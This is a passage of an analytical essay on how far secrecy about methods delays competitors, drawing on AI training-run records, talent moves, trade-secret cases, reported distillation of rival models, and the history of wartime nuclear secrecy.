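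Giorcelli and Li found no significant differences between the three groups in output, productivity or workforce before the transfers, so the later differences are more likely to be due to the transfers. Machines alone made no significant difference to output for two years. After seven years, plants with only machines produced 12.0% more than plants that had received nothing, but the gain then shrank and was no longer statistically significant after 20 years. Compared with machines alone, adding training raised output by 7.9% within two years, 19.1% within 20 years and 48.7% after 40.

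Three years of lessons mattered more after four decades than after two years, partly because they improved daily practice. Soviet experts taught a sampling method that cut the time to check the chemistry of hot metal from 50 minutes to two, and maintenance that kept furnaces running longer. The larger reason is probably that trained engineers could replace what they had been given. When the Soviet furnaces became obsolete in the late 1960s, the trained plants were much more likely to adopt the newer steelmaking processes, while plants that had received only machines were no more likely to do so than plants that had received nothing.

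This partly supports Liang Wenfeng's claim that a company's real asset is its team. The Soviet courses included mathematics, physics and quality control, most of which a textbook could have covered, so the 48.7% reflects the value of teaching in general, not only of unwritten skill. No plant received training without machines, so the study doesn't show what good engineers achieve when they are short of equipment, as they would be at an AI developer with too few chips.

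### What goes wrong while a model trains

AI developers depend on skilled engineers too. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) caution that a large supply of compute does not guarantee a powerful model, because training one is a difficult engineering problem. Developers have published a few detailed records of what makes it difficult.

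The most candid early record comes from Meta, which trained a model called OPT-175B between late 2021 and January 2022 and later released its engineers' logbook. The run used about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly a hundredth of what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model two years later. The training needed about 33 days of continuous computing on 992 chips but took about two months. Susan Zhang and colleagues report in *OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models* (2022) that hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and led them to take more than 100 machines out of service.

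The model was also unstable. Several times its error, which should fall steadily, shot up. The engineers restarted from an earlier saved version and made smaller adjustments to the weights. They once tried a different procedure for adjusting the weights, but progress stalled and they switched back. They had these problems even though they had taken much of the design from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a model of the same size. If OpenAI had also published which instabilities it met and how it dealt with them, Meta could probably have avoided some of these restarts, though it would still have lost the machines.

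By 2024 Meta was much better at keeping a training run going. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on up to 16,384 chips. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours, and the team traced about 78% of the stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all the stops. Engineers had to make major interventions only three times, and the cluster spent more than 90% of the period doing useful training. Meta counted interventions differently for the two models, so the comparison is rough, but the Llama 3 cluster seems to have needed far less manual intervention despite being more than sixteen times as large.

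A follower that reads the Llama 3 paper learns to expect a failure every few hours and can plan for it. But it still has to write its own recovery software and test it on its own network and mix of chips. AI engineers can learn from mistakes at less risk than aircraft engineers can. In The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis point out that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. A training run can fail hundreds of times and finish successfully if its engineers save the model regularly, though a mistake that nobody notices may still waste weeks of computing.

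Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, came close to such a mistake in 2025. Its engineers were training SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters, on 384 chips. They explain in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) that the error was falling normally, but after 1 trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens, the model scored worse on tests than they expected from the results of an earlier, smaller model. A small bug had made the chips that shared the work on each layer start from identical random numbers instead of different ones. The team fixed it and began again, losing about 9% of the compute for a full run.

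A paper about the architecture would not have prevented this, because the fault was in the company's own code, not in the architecture. Tested code from another developer might have prevented it. The company found the bug by comparing the new model with the record of the earlier one. A team training its first model would have had no such record, and might have finished the run and then blamed the architecture.

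### Practising on public methods

Engineers can learn much of this skill without the newest method. They can learn to find a failing chip, or to distrust a curve that looks normal, while training an ordinary published design. This affects how much secrecy achieves, in a way that is easy to misjudge.

The time engineers need for practice affects the delay in the same way as the time needed to build a plant. If a follower's engineers can practise on public designs while they look for the method, and the practice takes longer than the search, secrecy causes no delay. If they can practise only with the new method, every extra month spent finding it delays them by a month. People who argue that secrecy is pointless because know-how matters more are assuming that public designs are good enough to practise on. That is probably true for running a large cluster, but it is a much less safe assumption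 for a training technique unlike anything published.

It also matters how many people already have the skill. The British laboratories in Collins's study lost time because so few people in the country had ever made a TEA laser work. A large AI company in the United States or China can hire engineers who have trained several large models, and it loses less time for want of experience than a company or country starting from nothing. (Bomb designers had no such pool to hire from in the 1940s.)

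### Can engineers write it down?

Engineers have since written down a lot of the know-how that Carter assumed couldn't be put into words. For example, anyone who reads the Hugging Face playbook learns to check the random numbers.

Chinese laboratories have published some of the most useful accounts. In its December 2024 report on the V3 model, DeepSeek explained how its engineers saved compute by training with less precise numbers and how they kept chips busy while data moved between them. The company released code for several of these techniques in February 2025. Its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1 has a section on unsuccessful attempts. In one, the researchers tried to score each step of the model's reasoning, and in another they used the kind of search that game-playing programs use. A follower can skip both, though the researchers warn that their failures don't prove the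 approaches can't work.

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, went further in its 2025 report on Kimi K2. Its engineers wanted to use a more efficient procedure for adjusting the weights, but in tests on a smaller model some internal scores grew out of control and threatened to ruin the training. They fixed this by scaling down the responsible weights whenever the largest score passed 100, and then trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the error. Meta's engineers had spent weeks dealing with instabilities in OPT-175B by hand, while Moonshot's report explains the cause of one kind of instability and how to fix it in a page. Moonshot thus published something close to the kind of secret that Amodei valued at $100 million.

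The counter-argument therefore holds for much of what Meta's engineers once had to find out for themselves. It is weaker for skills tied to particular equipment. DeepSeek wrote much of its released code for one generation of Nvidia chips, so a developer using Huawei's chips has to rework it. Written advice can also leave a reader unsure about the points that matter. Collins describes a later article on the TEA laser that included scale drawings, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. When an American laboratory decided to follow it, its members first phoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. After the call they changed the electrode material.

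The Chinese reports don't show how far a beginner could get on documents alone, because many of the people who use them already have experience. AI agents that can reproduce papers may also reduce the experience a team needs. A better test, like Collins's study of lasers, would compare teams that had only the published reports with teams that had also hired someone who had done the work.

But if know-how can be written down, a government or a company can also withhold it. An export office could never require a license for an engineer's feel for a failing cluster, but it can require one for a manual on diagnosing the failure. China's draft list already covers the kind of techniques such a manual would contain.

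## How followers obtain methods that were never published

Competitors may still obtain a method that a company keeps out of its papers. They can study what the product does, work out the method themselves, hire people who know it, hear about it from friends, steal the files, or train a model on the product's answers.

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic measurements of how fast industrial secrets leak, using data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, so they would usually know about a two-year project before it ended. Once the product or process existed, they generally knew in detail how it worked within about a year.

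Firms can report only the leaks they notice, though. A rival that knows how something works may still be unable to make it, as Collins's laser builders found. AI methods may leak faster than firms' methods did in the 1980s because AI engineers change jobs often, or more slowly because a rival can't buy a model that runs on its owner's servers and take it apart. Still, some plants take much longer than a year to build, so a secret that leaks within a year may reach the follower before it needs it.

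Even published knowledge takes time to spread. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a study of citations in the American economy, found that scientific ideas most often take 3.3 years to pass from one firm to another. For technology at the same companies, the lag was 4.8 years. Both lags are longer than the year Mansfield found, probably because a firm cites an idea only after doing some work with it. Scientific ideas may spread 18 months sooner than technology because researchers publish them to claim credit, or because technology takes longer to put to use.

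### Seeing that something works

Every competitor learns from a new product that something can be done, and roughly what performance and price to aim for. The leader can prevent this only by keeping the product secret, which means not selling it.

Epoch AI points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. DeepMind had outlined its approach at a conference, however, the protein structures used for training were public, and the academics had worked on the problem for years. They mainly lacked the detailed method, which set this well-prepared team back by months rather than years. Several companies likewise released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

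### Finding it again

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. One of them, calculus, began as a withheld method. Newton worked it out in the mid-1660s and didn't publish it, and Leibniz developed his own version about ten years later. (Academics also reinvented a kind of cipher that British government mathematicians had kept secret.)

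Machine learning has quicker examples. In December 2013, Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam published the variational autoencoder, a way of training a network to generate images and other data. Three researchers at DeepMind published essentially the same method the following month.

These examples show that rediscovery happens, but not how often, since Ogburn and Thomas did not count the inventions that only one person made. The two machine-learning teams could build on the same published research, so each was probably only a step or two from the result. If companies withhold the earlier steps too, their researchers will start from different places, and such coincidences should become rarer. A publication restriction can therefore slow rediscovery, but its effect will grow only gradually because earlier published research stays public.

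Rediscovering unpublished methods also uses compute. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with far less compute than the leaders, still spend much more of it on experiments than on final training runs. If they could copy what the leaders had found, they would need fewer experiments.

### People who change employers

An engineer who joins a competitor brings know-how as well as the method, including memories of failed experiments that were never published. The competitor can use this knowledge from the engineer's first day. American companies have difficulty stopping people from leaving because California, where most of the leading developers are, voids most contracts that forbid an employee to join a rival. A company can pay people more to stay or show each engineer only part of the method, but restricting access this way slows the company's own work.

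Meta tried to catch up in 2025 by hiring its rivals' researchers. It had plenty of chips, but its Llama 4 models had disappointed users in April. That summer it set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and recruited from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million, which a Meta executive disputed.

In April 2026 Epoch AI still considered the outcome of Meta's hiring uncertain. By that autumn, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Meta was among the American companies ahead of every Chinese developer. The recruits probably helped, but Meta also had far more compute than the Chinese companies, so we can't infer from its recovery how much hiring would help a follower without chips.

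Such a follower also finds it harder to recruit. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. By its estimate, the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some people move to companies with less compute, for example from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral AI, but others move the opposite way, especially from universities to large companies. Hiring therefore spreads know-how both ways and doesn't reliably help the follower more than the leader.

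DeepSeek seems to have relied little on experienced recruits. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek* that the company preferred people born around 1998 with no more than five years' work experience. Someone who had spent three years at a leading American laboratory would still qualify, but a company that mainly wanted veterans from its competitors would not hire this way. The preference fits better with Liang Wenfeng's view that a team gains know-how by doing the work.

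Leaders can sue when departing employees take files with them. Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, and then OpenAI (Chen, 2026, *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*). In the suit against OpenAI, filed in September 2025, xAI claimed that eight former employees had taken source code and other confidential information when they left for OpenAI.

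Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI revise its complaint. According to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*, she found that xAI had alleged no facts indicating that OpenAI had encouraged theft or that the employees had used stolen secrets at OpenAI. She dismissed the revised complaint for good on 15 June. According to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, she found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to misuse secrets, or that he revealed any in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him.

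The rulings show how hard it is for a company to use the courts against a competitor that hires its staff, though they don't prove that no secrets were passed on. Engineers can be punished under trade-secret law for copying a file, but they are generally free to use the skills they gained in a previous job. A follower can therefore legally acquire know-how by hiring a competitor's engineers, even where it can't legally buy the documents.

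### Talk between researchers

Researchers also learn about competitors' work from friends. Epoch AI lists gossip among the ways that methods spread between AI companies, but doesn't estimate how much spreads this way. There is better evidence from the steel industry. In *Cooperation between Rivals* (1987), the innovation economist Eric von Hippel reported that engineers at competing American steel mills regularly helped each other with production problems, sharing knowledge that belonged to their employers and expecting help in return. He thought such trades made sense mainly when the information was useful but not vital to a firm's lead.

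If AI researchers behave similarly, they will share a lot of small practical advice in conversation but share their most valuable methods less often. Even a hint about which approach a competitor has settled on, though, can save a follower months. Companies can forbid such conversations, but they can't easily detect them.

### Stolen files

Followers can steal unpublished methods in far less time than it took to develop them. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than two thousand pages of confidential information between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software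 that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Most of this was engineering knowledge rather than methods for training models.

While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document in which the company claimed experience with Google's platform of ten thousand AI chips and said it needed only to "replicate and upgrade it". The plan relied on Ding's experience as well as the files, and would also have needed thousands of advanced chips. The Department of Justice's account of the trial mentions no finished supercomputer. The case is good evidence that someone can take a leader's engineering documents, but it isn't good evidence that having them saved a follower time.

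On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He held that the prosecution had not proved that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. The seven convictions for theft stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. In October the American government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

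A company can guard against theft by limiting who sees which files and watching for unusual copying. Speed matters too. Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, some 22 months after the first upload alleged in the indictment. Keeping methods out of papers doesn't stop this kind of theft and may encourage it, since nobody needs to steal a published method. Soviet spies stole atomic bomb designs because the United States kept them secret.

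### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, gives a follower some of the leader's capability but not the method behind it, so the follower may need to distill again when the leader's next model appears. The follower also needs a reasonably good model of its own to start with.

Developers openly distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against its terms of service. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*.

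Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new model within 24 hours of the model's release. If so, a follower can start collecting a new model's answers almost as soon as it is released.

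None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when its researchers told referees for the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models. They accepted that the web pages in R1's training data would have contained some AI-written text. Moonshot has also denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026).

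The American government repeated the accusations in September in a joint advisory from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models since at least late 2024. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge baseless. In the translation in the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry describes distillation as a common and neutral technique and accuses Washington of double standards, since American developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models.

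Outsiders can't check most of this, because the American companies haven't published the account records. Anthropic also sells a competing product and supports the chip controls that it says distillation undermines. But the Commerce Ministry defends distillation as normal practice, so it mainly disputes how much took place and whether it was wrong.

### How much distillation is worth

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026, from evidence it called patchy, that distillation could let a developer reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less compute. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. On a test of difficult science questions, the gain was equivalent to using several times as much compute in initial training, and on a mathematics test it was equivalent to using a hundred times as much or more. Epoch AI distrusts such large gains on single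 tests and gives more weight to Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Olmo 3's developers also used other techniques, so distillation alone probably saved less than that.

A follower doesn't need a huge number of answers to distil a model. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, and thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Spread over the 13 million exchanges Anthropic reported for MiniMax, that is about 7,700 tokens each. If the 150,000 exchanges it reported for DeepSeek were equally long, they came to about 1.2 billion tokens. This campaign could therefore explain much more of MiniMax's progress than of DeepSeek's.

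Distillation works less well as the student model gets smaller. R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while students distilled from it scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Students can also do well on the tests they trained for but worse elsewhere, particularly at recalling facts. A follower that wants its model to reason well in many settings probably still has to run its own large-scale trial-and-error training. Epoch AI therefore doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, though it may narrow the gap considerably.

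### When leaders restrict access

Leaders can fight distillation by controlling who uses their models and what the answers reveal. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced that new measures had cut distillers' data collection by 90% to 99%, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic had restricted access to its models' reasoning, the working they produce before a final answer, which probably holds most of the value for distillers.

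Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that the figures come from Anthropic's own evaluations and that the company doesn't know how long the measures will keep working. The measures also forced some legitimate customers to rewrite their software. Anthropic now charges for certain blocked requests, even though its filters sometimes block honest users. It says it gave up several trillion tokens of paid traffic.

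One company's restrictions may also send distillers to another company's models. In October The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* identifies the models as Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which appeared on 17 October. If the report is right, DeepSeek released a model trained on Astra's answers about six weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September. But the report relies on unnamed sources, and IBTimes UK notes that no public technical evidence confirms it. According to the same accounts, Anthropic's tighter defences had pushed the Chinese companies towards OpenAI.

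Tom's Hardware forecasts that restricted access will help widen the gap between Chinese and American models to as much as nine months, from the three to six months that Mozilla estimated for open-weight models in September. The forecast also takes into account that American officials were making it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia. Zhipu reportedly postponed releases because it lacked such chips. If the gap grows, it will therefore be hard to tell how much the limits on distillation contributed.

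### What a publication restriction leaves open

A publication restriction stops competitors from reading the method and gives them fewer clues for rediscovering it. It doesn't affect what they learn from seeing the product or stop them from hiring engineers, stealing files or distilling the model. The leader needs a different measure for each of these routes, and the benefit of closing one depends on how many others remain. If a method can reach a follower by five routes, each with an independent one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in any month, the follower waits about 4.4 months on average. Closing one route completely raises the average wait by only a month, to 5.4 months.

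Know-how spreads in fewer ways than methods do. It moves mainly with people, who usually know the method too, and to a lesser extent through conversation or written manuals. A stolen description of an architecture or a rival model's answers would convey little of it. A leader worried about losing know-how should therefore care more about keeping its engineers than about what they publish.

Distillation is probably the most useful of these options for a follower short of compute, because it saves compute directly. Keeping methods secret doesn't prevent it, and neither would China's draft export rules.

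## Nuclear secrecy when plants and uranium were scarce

The early history of nuclear weapons is a good test of this reasoning, because the countries that followed the United States lacked industrial plants and raw materials as well as information. Historians have had access to wartime German records, American files and parts of the Soviet archives for decades, so they can compare what each country knew with what it could build.

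In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin found that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's core, can split a uranium atom, a process called fission. If each split releases enough new neutrons, they can split further atoms in a chain reaction. A bomb needs either a rare form of uranium, which large plants must separate from the common form, or plutonium, which a reactor makes from uranium. Producing these materials took most of the effort of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme.

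### The attempt to stop publication

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that physicists send dangerous results only to colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries, according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), a history based on the participants' papers and interviews. The leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and disliked the idea of secrecy in science.

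Szilard was living in New York when news of fission arrived, and he again pressed for secrecy. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, doubted that a chain reaction would happen and answered "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was also studying fission. In his memoir in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls suggesting that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately, and publish nothing if uranium released neutrons. He told Joliot to expect a cable, but none came for weeks. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and didn't mention secrecy. In March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

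The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he deferred to the majority and asked the journal to hold the papers. Szilard's friends then won a good deal of support. Two prominent British physicists promised to help, a group in Washington agreed to withhold its results, and Niels Bohr went along with the plan although he doubted it would work.

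Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and his group needed to be first to raise money for research on nuclear power. The French also doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. An American press release had misled them into thinking that a group in Washington had already announced their result. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account of the bomb project, also attributes Joliot's refusal to something already published in America. On 7 April Joliot cabled that he would publish, and the Columbia group then released its own papers.

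Two weeks later the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. A British physicist warned his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

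If he is right, silence would have delayed the start of the German programme, though probably not for long. The French thought scientists everywhere were doing such experiments, but only their group and Columbia's were. German chemists had discovered fission themselves, however, and any well-equipped laboratory could have counted the neutrons within months.

### How the ban took hold

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked a new government committee to act, but in April 1940 the committee told physicists to censor themselves if they wanted to. He had already held back his own paper on reactors and persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis. He also suggested paying young physicists who had not yet established a reputation, since they lost the most by not publishing.

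In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn common uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner didn't realise he had described the easiest route to a bomb. He agreed to delay the paper. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the process Turner predicted and hadn't seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested its publication.

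That month Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist who sat on a National Research Council committee, found a way to make a ban work. He wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His reviewers released the harmless ones and circulated the sensitive ones to a few researchers. Breit said he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so their authors would still get credit. Within a few weeks his committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

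The ban therefore came more than a year after the basic idea had appeared in print. In February 1941 a physicist in Soviet Ukraine could still cite recent research, most of it published abroad, when he urged the defence commissar to pursue military uses of a chain reaction (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). Breit's committee could keep only later results secret, and the most important of these were probably Turner's prediction and a measurement of carbon.

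### Graphite and heavy water

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, works well but was extremely scarce. Graphite, a form of carbon, was much easier to get, but nobody knew whether carbon absorbed too many neutrons. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption at Columbia and found it very low. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the number, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist responsible for the group, also asked him to.

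In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured neutron absorption in graphite made by Siemens. Their figure was much higher than Fermi's, and they concluded that carbon was hardly suitable. The German programme turned to heavy water and never had enough of it. Weart sees this as the great success of the ban. He thinks Fermi's number could have led the Germans to take a different approach and might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Soviet, French and British scientists also neglected carbon for a time.

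Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reach the opposite conclusion from the German reports. They recalculated Bothe's experiment with modern data and found that he had overestimated the absorption by only about a fifth. The Siemens graphite really was unsuitable, because it contained more boron, a strong neutron absorber, than any graphite Fermi had considered. Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen detected the boron in April 1941, three months after Bothe's experiment. When the German army reviewed the programme in February 1942, it acknowledged the impurity but judged it "practically impossible" to make purer carbon.

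The army's judgement reflected Germany's shortages. Manufacturers make graphite from coke, and Germany didn't have enough coke for its steel. The best material had been American petroleum coke, and imports stopped in January 1940. By early 1942 the army wanted only research that would produce results soon, so it handed the uranium work to a civilian ministry.

American physicists succeeded with graphite largely because they found better raw material. In January 1941 they too were puzzled about how much boron their samples contained, and a leading manufacturer told Szilard that removing it would take more research than the company wanted to do. The following winter two physicists visited a company in Pennsylvania that used coke from a nearby refinery, and this coke had unusually few impurities. The government then gave the project the highest wartime priority and took over production at the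 country's largest graphite firm within a week. Fermi's secret number was also wrong, which Park and colleagues attribute to errors in the experiment. A repeat in 1942 gave a value more than 50% higher.

If Fermi had published in 1940, Bothe might have looked for boron at once. Fermi's figure matched a theoretical prediction already made by Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German programme, so Bothe would have had two reasons to distrust his own result. That would have saved the three months until Hanle found the boron, and perhaps more, because the army passed reports only to those it thought needed them and Bothe apparently never heard of Hanle's finding directly. German secrecy may thus have kept as much from Bothe as American secrecy did. But he would still have needed purer coke, and the American supply had ended three months before Fermi's measurement. In 1947 a Siemens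 manager claimed that the company could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. That might have been enough for a better experiment, but the first American reactor required an order for 250 tons.

Germany had to choose a moderator before it could build a reactor, so secrecy about carbon could have delayed the whole project. Park and colleagues' evidence makes this less likely, because heavy water was still the more practical choice for Germany after Hanle's discovery. An early published figure for carbon might still have persuaded the army to look for better coke before the war went badly. Wellerstein (2013) points out in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that the lack of a German bomb is weak evidence that Allied secrecy worked.

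### Flerov and the missing papers

American secrecy also alerted a Soviet physicist to the bomb project. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, then an air force lieutenant, looked through recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He inferred that Western scientists were working on a bomb and had classified their research. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union resume its own research, and the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943.

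Flerov learned from the missing papers that the Americans took the bomb seriously, but he learned nothing about their methods. The absence was only weak evidence that a bomb could be built, since people can also hide research that never works. It's hard to tell how much his letter achieved, because Soviet spies in Britain had been sending reports on the bomb since 1941. The Wilson Center's *Pervukhin, Mikhail*, a collection of translated documents, credits both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports with prompting Stalin to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943.

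The Soviet programme stayed small. Its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, read the stolen reports in March 1943 and called them invaluable. On 29 September 1944 he was still pleading with Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, for more support. For well over a year, Kurchatov had plenty of secret information but little to build with. Stalin ordered an all-out effort only in August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. By then the Americans could no longer hide that a bomb worked.

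### The Smyth Report and the spies

On 11 August 1945, five days after Hiroshima, the American government itself published much of the general method in the Smyth Report, an account by the physicist Henry Smyth. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that reviews the history for lessons about AI, gives several reasons. Officials thought that citizens of a democracy should know about such a weapon, and that the Soviet Union would soon learn most of the report's contents anyway. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, also wanted to make clear what its tens of thousands of former employees could and couldn't discuss.

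The report described how large the effort had been and which approaches had worked, but left out the most technical secrets, which Groves thought were the ones that mattered. His critics answered that the general outline would save the Soviet Union time. The historian Michael Gordin, quoted in the essay, thinks the critics were more right than wrong in the late 1940s. Soviet managers used the report as a checklist of problems and as a primer for thousands of engineers who had never worked on anything nuclear. The outline was useful because the Soviet project was so large and had so few experienced people.

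The spies supplied much of what Smyth had omitted. They passed about 10,000 pages from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. Some sent plans of the uranium plant in Tennessee and data on a Canadian reactor. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, the American design laboratory, independently described the plutonium bomb. Having two sources mattered because the Soviet scientists feared that the FBI might have planted false information, and that they themselves would be shot if the first test failed. Stalin chose to copy the American bomb because he thought this was the fastest and most reliable way to build one.

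Soviet scientists would have built a bomb without espionage, but later. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that they could have done it by 1951 or 1952, so spying saved them roughly two years, perhaps slightly more. In 1951, with much less evidence, a committee of the American Congress estimated that it had saved them at least 18 months. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* likewise puts the wait without spying at "a few years". Without the spies, then, the Soviet Union would have taken about six years to catch up instead of four, which is a large difference even for a country with a severe engineering bottleneck.

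### What set the date of the Soviet test

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Holloway thought that uranium supply was the most important factor in how fast the project could go. In 1945 the country had very little uranium and few developed mines, while Britain and the United States had bought up most of the high-quality ore they could find elsewhere. Soviet search teams found more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in defeated Germany. Kurchatov later told a colleague that this find had saved about a year on the first reactor for producing plutonium, which would be about half the time saved by all Soviet spying.

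The dates of the main steps also suggest that reactors and materials held the project back more than the design of the bomb did.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 | 4 years |
| First large reactor for making plutonium | September 1944 | June 1948 | 3 years 9 months |
| First test of a bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |

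The Soviet Union was four years behind the United States when it started its first reactor, and the lag hardly changed afterwards. Most of the lag therefore dates from the war years. The country was then fighting for survival and had neither the uranium nor the money for a reactor, so Kurchatov could not have used even a complete set of American blueprints in 1943.

The design of the bomb is a case in which a follower can look for the method while it builds its plant. Soviet designers could work while others built the reactor, and the plutonium was ready only in mid-1949. A purely Soviet design finished by then would not have delayed the bomb. Soviet scientists did develop a better bomb of their own, but they first tested it in September 1951. They had less reason to hurry because they already had a copy of the American one, so the stolen design by itself probably saved two years at most.

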